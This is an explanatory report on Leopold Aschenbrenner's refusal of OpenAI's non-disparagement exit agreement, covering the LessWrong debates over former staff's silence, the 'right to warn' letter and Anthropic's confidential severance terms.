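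Even under SB 53, which is now in force, the exit agreement would probably have made Aschenbrenner choose between the equity and the podcast. The law protects reports to the state attorney general, to federal authorities and to people inside the company with power to act, but not interviews, essays or podcasts. A developer could still pay a departing researcher never to criticise it in public, provided the contract allowed those protected reports, and the exceptions in the leaked non-disparagement clause may well be wide enough to do that. The law also does not cover reports to outside evaluators such as METR, which could matter for the safety staff whom OpenAI fired in autumn 2026.

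### The essay and the fund

On the day the podcast came out, Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay arguing that AGI could arrive by about 2027 and that the United States was not ready. Patel also announced that Aschenbrenner was starting an investment firm with money from Patrick and John Collison, founders of the payments company Stripe, and the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross.

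An exit agreement like the leaked one could have kept him from criticizing OpenAI's security and from telling Patel nearly everything he said about the firing. It would not obviously have prevented him from starting the firm or publishing most of the essay, which is about AI progress and geopolitics.

If he had prepared all this while still at OpenAI, as some former colleagues suspected, the refusal would look less like a sacrifice. Someone about to ask investors for hundreds of millions of dollars because of his candour about AI would be foolish to give up the right to speak in exchange for one million. According to Goldman's 2025 profile, he knew some of his backers before he was fired. Patrick Collison reportedly met him at a dinner in 2021, and Friedman got in touch in 2023 after reading one of his blog posts.

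Knowing rich people doesn't show that Aschenbrenner was already planning a fund, and nobody has produced a draft, a pitch or a company registration from before April 2024. Two months is a short time to write 165 pages, but less so for someone who had already given a talk on the same themes and no longer had a job. Even if he was planning a fund, he could also have objected to the gag on principle. The suspicion that he was planning one makes his refusal weaker evidence of his character, but it doesn't show that he had a bad motive.

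The fund started with roughly $225 million, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI fund lost most of its value*, and bought into data-centre operators, memory-chip makers and power suppliers. By October 2025 it managed more than $1.5 billion. Stanciuc put its peak assets at over $20 billion, while Hopewell (2026), in *Situational Awareness*, called it a $45 billion fund. The estimates may differ because some include borrowed money.

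The fund borrowed heavily, reportedly holding about four dollars of investments for every dollar its investors had put in. At that ratio, if the investments fall by one-sixth, investors lose two-thirds of their money. When AI infrastructure stocks dropped sharply in July 2026, lenders demanded more collateral and the fund had to sell nearly all its public shares, many of them to the hedge fund Citadel. Calcalist, citing Reuters, reported that a public portfolio of roughly $16 billion had lost 67% of its value that month. Within about a week the fund had made a new $400 million bet, and by November Aschenbrenner was exploring a relaunch that would again use leverage, according to Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*.

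He made the decision in spring 2024, when he had just lost his job and could not have known about the boom or the crash, so neither shows why he refused. The boom made a million dollars look trivial and turning it down seem shrewd, and the crash made it easy to see him as a gambler who had always overrated his prospects, but a principled or a calculating person could have met with either outcome. The date on which he first asked the Collisons or Friedman for money would be better evidence of his motives than anything that later happened to the fund.

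## What LessWrong made of it

LessWrong is an online forum about reasoning and the risks of advanced AI. Many safety researchers read and wrote there before AI companies hired them, so former OpenAI staff often use it to announce their departures. By the time the podcast came out, its members had spent weeks trying to work out what the former staff were not saying.

### Reading silence in May 2024

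William Saunders, who had managed a team of four at OpenAI, announced his resignation in *William_S's Shortform*. He described his research on the superalignment team but gave no reason for leaving. When a reader asked what had prompted him to post, he answered "No comment." Another reader asked him to confirm or deny that he had signed an NDA when he left, and treated "no comment" as an answer in itself.

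Saunders's note also appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a related site, in *William_S's Quick takes*. One reader there assumed that he was under some kind of NDA, because otherwise he would have explained himself. Another posted a timeline of recent events at OpenAI, which listed Aschenbrenner only as fired on 11 April for leaking. The readers who suspected that Saunders was holding something back were probably right, since on 4 June he signed the open letter calling for a "right to warn". His signature doesn't show that a contract had kept him quiet until then.

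Jan Leike, who led the superalignment team, left in mid-May with a post that said only that he had resigned. Some people took the post's lack of pleasantries as a coded warning. Others were reassured, because they thought he would have broken any NDA if a catastrophe were close. A few days later Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", a serious criticism but not a warning of imminent disaster.

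Piper's first article changed how members interpreted former staff's silence. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI: Exodus* (2024), posted on LessWrong three days later, argued that the lack of complaints was no longer strong evidence that former staff had none. He advised readers to assume that anyone who had ever worked at OpenAI had signed the exit agreement. He still thought that people who expected OpenAI to destroy humanity soon would probably speak out anyway, so their silence was evidence against the very worst possibilities.

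Mowshowitz also listed seven safety researchers, including Aschenbrenner, who had left within six months. He asked three chatbots to rank the ten people who had mattered most to OpenAI's safety work, and found that over 70% of those named had left. A commenter asked one of the chatbots the same question about people who had worked on making the AI more capable, and 60% of those named had left. The chatbot exercise is therefore poor evidence that safety staff were leaving faster than others, though they may have been.

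### Counting who was free to speak

On 30 May a member called aysja published *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*. The post listed former OpenAI staff, with names taken partly from a database called AI Watch, and noted where they now worked. It estimated that over 500 people might have signed the exit agreement. Only five had publicly reported being released from it.

Another seven said they were not subject to the terms. Kokotajlo had refused to sign. Gretchen Krueger, Cullen O'Keefe and Evan Hubinger had either not signed or never received an offer. The other three appear to be Chris Painter, Geoffrey Irving and Remco Zwetsloot, who were removed from the list of people in influential jobs after each said they had not signed.

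The post was mainly concerned with those influential jobs. An early version counted at least 12 former employees working on AI policy and six on safety evaluations. They included Paul Christiano, head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute, and Jade Leung, chief technology officer of its British counterpart. The post gave no evidence that either had signed. It argued that it would be hard to trust someone to evaluate or regulate AI companies while under a secret promise not to criticise one of them.

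The post's title comes from the warrant canary, a notice on a company's website stating that it has never received a secret government demand for customer data. If a demand arrives, the company takes the notice down, and readers can guess why. The post asked former staff to say, in the comments or by email, if they were free to speak, so that readers could infer more from the silence of the rest.

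A former employee's silence is stronger evidence that they are still bound when more of the people who are free to speak do so. Suppose 20 out of 100 former employees are still bound and cannot say so. If one in twenty of the other 80 speaks up, 96 people stay silent, and the chance that any one of them is bound is 21%, barely above the original 20%. If nine in ten speak up, only 28 stay silent, and the chance rises to 71%. About a dozen responses from a group of more than 500 people therefore revealed very little about any particular silent person.

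One commenter objected that warrant canaries work because the US government has trouble forcing anyone to lie, whereas a private contract might require false statements. Someone replied that nobody had to post a notice in advance, and that if Bob and Joe said they had been released and Alice said nothing, her silence would stand out more. The first commenter agreed that the scheme would probably work for now, since it was hard to imagine OpenAI suing someone for failing to lie, but warned that companies could write future agreements with canaries in mind.

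Aschenbrenner's interview came out five days after the post. In it he said that OpenAI had offered him an agreement and he had not signed it. This was the kind of statement the post called for, though he made it on a podcast, in answer to a question. It was also more informative than "I am not bound", because it showed that OpenAI had asked for a signature from someone with no vested equity to lose.

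OpenAI had not always done that. Irving wrote in *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* that he too had left before his cliff and had never been under a non-disparagement agreement. According to Piper, the company had not offered him one. Irving had left years earlier, so OpenAI may have changed its general practice since, or it may have made a special effort with Aschenbrenner.

### The objections

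Jacob Hilton had signed one of the agreements and had recently been released from it. He called it "highly inappropriate" for OpenAI to have issued them so widely, but thought the post was wrong to say that signatories must avoid any action that might make the company less valuable. He read the clause on interference as being about poaching OpenAI's business relationships. The post was updated with a note about his objection, which left open whether he was right. Hilton's reading is the better one, because the clause lists the relationships it protects, such as those with employees, suppliers and investors, and does not mention the company's value.

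He also objected to the suspicion directed at named people. Someone who runs safety evaluations has good reason not to disparage AI companies in public anyway, and several of the jobs on the list required people to give up equity in those companies. Some people might not have noticed the clause when they signed. Another commenter thought it unfair to accuse any individual of a breach of trust without evidence that the agreement had affected what they said or did.

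The reply was that such evidence would be almost impossible to get, since a person obeying the agreement looks just like a person with no complaints. That is true, and it is a good argument for making people in these jobs disclose such agreements, but a much weaker one for assuming that particular people had let the agreement influence them.

Beth Barnes, METR's head of research, doubted that the agreement had mattered so much. She had signed it, assumed it didn't cover reasonable or factual criticism, and could not recall the financial penalties ever affecting her decisions. In her experience, three other things did more to discourage criticism of AI companies: ordinary confidentiality agreements, the companies' informal power to make life harder for critics and their friends, and researchers' wish to be seen as neutral experts. If Barnes is right, refusing to sign would have freed Aschenbrenner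 from only a lesser constraint.

Piper commented that OpenAI had probably released most people by then. About half a dozen former employees she had spoken to before the releases had since told her they had been released, and she saw no reason for OpenAI to have favoured them. Many others had confirmed the same. She knew of nobody who had signed after 2019 and not been released, except people with mutual agreements. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, had one, and she thought the OpenAI veterans who now led Anthropic probably did too. People who had signed earlier could get a release by asking.

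The authors remained uneasy. They could understand why ordinary staff might keep quiet, but thought people in policy and evaluation jobs would want to clear their names. They also pointed out that a mutual agreement would be just as much of a problem for people in those jobs.

Piper had much better evidence than a list of silent people, because she had talked to former staff privately and anyone still bound could have contacted her anonymously. Some of the silence also had an innocent explanation. Jeremy Schlatter, who had worked at OpenAI in 2017, wrote that his release covered the promise not to criticise the company but not the promise to keep the agreement secret. He thought he couldn't announce the release without revealing what it released him from, so he asked HR for permission first.

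### Mowshowitz on the firing

More than a week after the podcast, Mowshowitz published his commentary on Aschenbrenner's firing. He warned readers that they had "only Leopold's side of the story", urged them to listen to the interview, and attached "if true" to most of his conclusions, which were harsh. He called the leak allegation "at best a pretext", found after OpenAI searched everything Aschenbrenner had written at work. He reasoned that if this was the worst OpenAI could find, Aschenbrenner had been more careful than the typical AI company employee.

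His summary is fair to Aschenbrenner but a little too kind. From the line that OpenAI called confidential, he quoted the date for AGI and left out the more sensitive remark about preparedness. He also gave weight to the lack of a denial from OpenAI, which did not deny the story until July.

Mowshowitz conceded that the equity OpenAI offered was real consideration, but this is hard to square with his suspicion about the timing. If OpenAI did fire Aschenbrenner early to gain leverage, it was offering him equity it had just taken away. Mowshowitz thought Aschenbrenner should consult a lawyer, and that the public was lucky he had refused to sign.

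Commenters on the LessWrong copy did not discuss the refusal. One cited Aschenbrenner's essay to support a theory that the military was pressing OpenAI to hurry, and the others argued about whether Sam Altman was reckless. In a separate post about the rest of the podcast, Mowshowitz praised Aschenbrenner's courage but called his views on alignment dangerously optimistic. The comments on that post were about nuclear weapons, immigration and power stations.

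Members came closest to discussing whether to take the money in an exchange under the canaries post, before the podcast. One commenter complained that people did not realise how useless wealth would be once superhuman AI arrived, since it would either kill everyone or make everyone rich. Others answered that money could pay for safety research before then, that people care about the next few decades of their lives, and that financial ruin is unpleasant whatever comes later. By the first commenter's logic, someone who expected AGI by 2027 gave up very little by turning down a claim on OpenAI's future profits. But Aschenbrenner evidently didn't think money was about to become useless, because he then started an investment fund.

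### The right to warn

Eleven of the thirteen signatories of the "right to warn" letter were current or former OpenAI staff, and the four still at the company signed anonymously. Kokotajlo and Hilton signed under their own names. Aschenbrenner is not among the named signatories.

Under the letter's first principle, companies would not make agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or retaliate against such criticism by "hindering any vested economic benefit". Only the ban on agreements would have helped Aschenbrenner, since he had no vested equity. Under the third principle, companies would let staff take concerns to the board. Aschenbrenner says OpenAI warned him for doing that.

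Most of the argument was about the fourth principle, which asks companies not to retaliate against staff who publicly share confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. It also says staff should be free to go to the public until their company has an adequate anonymous channel to its board, regulators and an independent body. Aschenbrenner could not easily have used this principle to defend sharing his document, because he had sent it to three researchers for comments and did not present it as a warning.

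Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, called the fourth principle "obviously crazy". He thought it would let safety staff disclose secrets whenever they judged it right. He argued that AI companies had long allowed employees to worry about catastrophe in public, as long as they didn't cross "just one red line" by disclosing confidential information. If safety researchers claimed a right to cross it, he said, product teams would stop inviting them to meetings. He would have supported a narrower letter about discussing risks without revealing secrets.

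Amanda Askell of Anthropic replied that colleagues did include her in discussions of product launches, even though they knew she might delay a launch, because they trusted her to be reasonable. Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, another signatory, defended the principle as a way to get companies to set up and use a proper internal procedure. Mowshowitz rejected Achiam's description of the letter but thought the fourth principle went too far. He preferred that people break confidentiality only in extreme cases and accept the consequences, but said that companies should, at a minimum, not sue or blacklist them.

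Mowshowitz also doubted that there was only one red line, and the firings of October 2026 are relevant to this. ABC News quoted OpenAI as accusing the three researchers of a "breach of trust", which is close to how Achiam had described the rule. But if the company was punishing them for being outspoken, as they alleged in NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), staff could get into trouble without crossing Achiam's line.

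### Anthropic's agreements

By July 2024 LessWrong users had turned their attention to Anthropic, a company founded by former OpenAI staff, which presented itself as the more careful of the two. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote that he was confident from private information that Anthropic had offered at least one employee a significant financial incentive to promise never to criticise it and never to reveal that promise. He was not aware of any threat to vested equity.

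Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the company had never tied non-disparagement agreements to vested equity, but had routinely included them in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said this conflicted with Anthropic's mission, and that the company had been removing the terms since 1 June. Anyone who had signed such an agreement could now say so, and Anthropic would not enforce it against people raising safety concerns.

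McCandlish also said he regretted that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could reveal them. Habryka said this was, as far as he could tell, "a straightforward lie", because the agreements he knew of explicitly forbade people from revealing them. A former employee confirmed that his own agreement had been explicit, but thought McCandlish might not have known about it. McCandlish then wrote that Anthropic was "not claiming" it had never offered a confidential non-disparagement agreement. Habryka asked for a plain yes. The former employee later reported that Anthropic had released him completely.

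Anthropic's practice was less coercive than OpenAI's standard exit papers, but it was much like what OpenAI offered Aschenbrenner, because both companies offered something they did not owe in exchange for silence. Members who had said almost nothing about his refusal now argued about whether that was acceptable. A start-up founder defended the practice, saying that both clauses were in the severance templates he had received from a law firm and an investor, and that anyone who wanted to criticise the company could give up a few weeks' or months' pay. That defence is weaker when speaking means giving up close to a million dollars.

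Another commenter suggested a compromise. A company that believes it fired someone for good reason might fairly pay him not to complain publicly about the firing, but the contract could let him reveal that he had taken the money and later criticise the company using public information. Under such a contract, Aschenbrenner could have taken the equity and still argued in public that OpenAI was reckless, but he could not have told Patel why he thought it had fired him.
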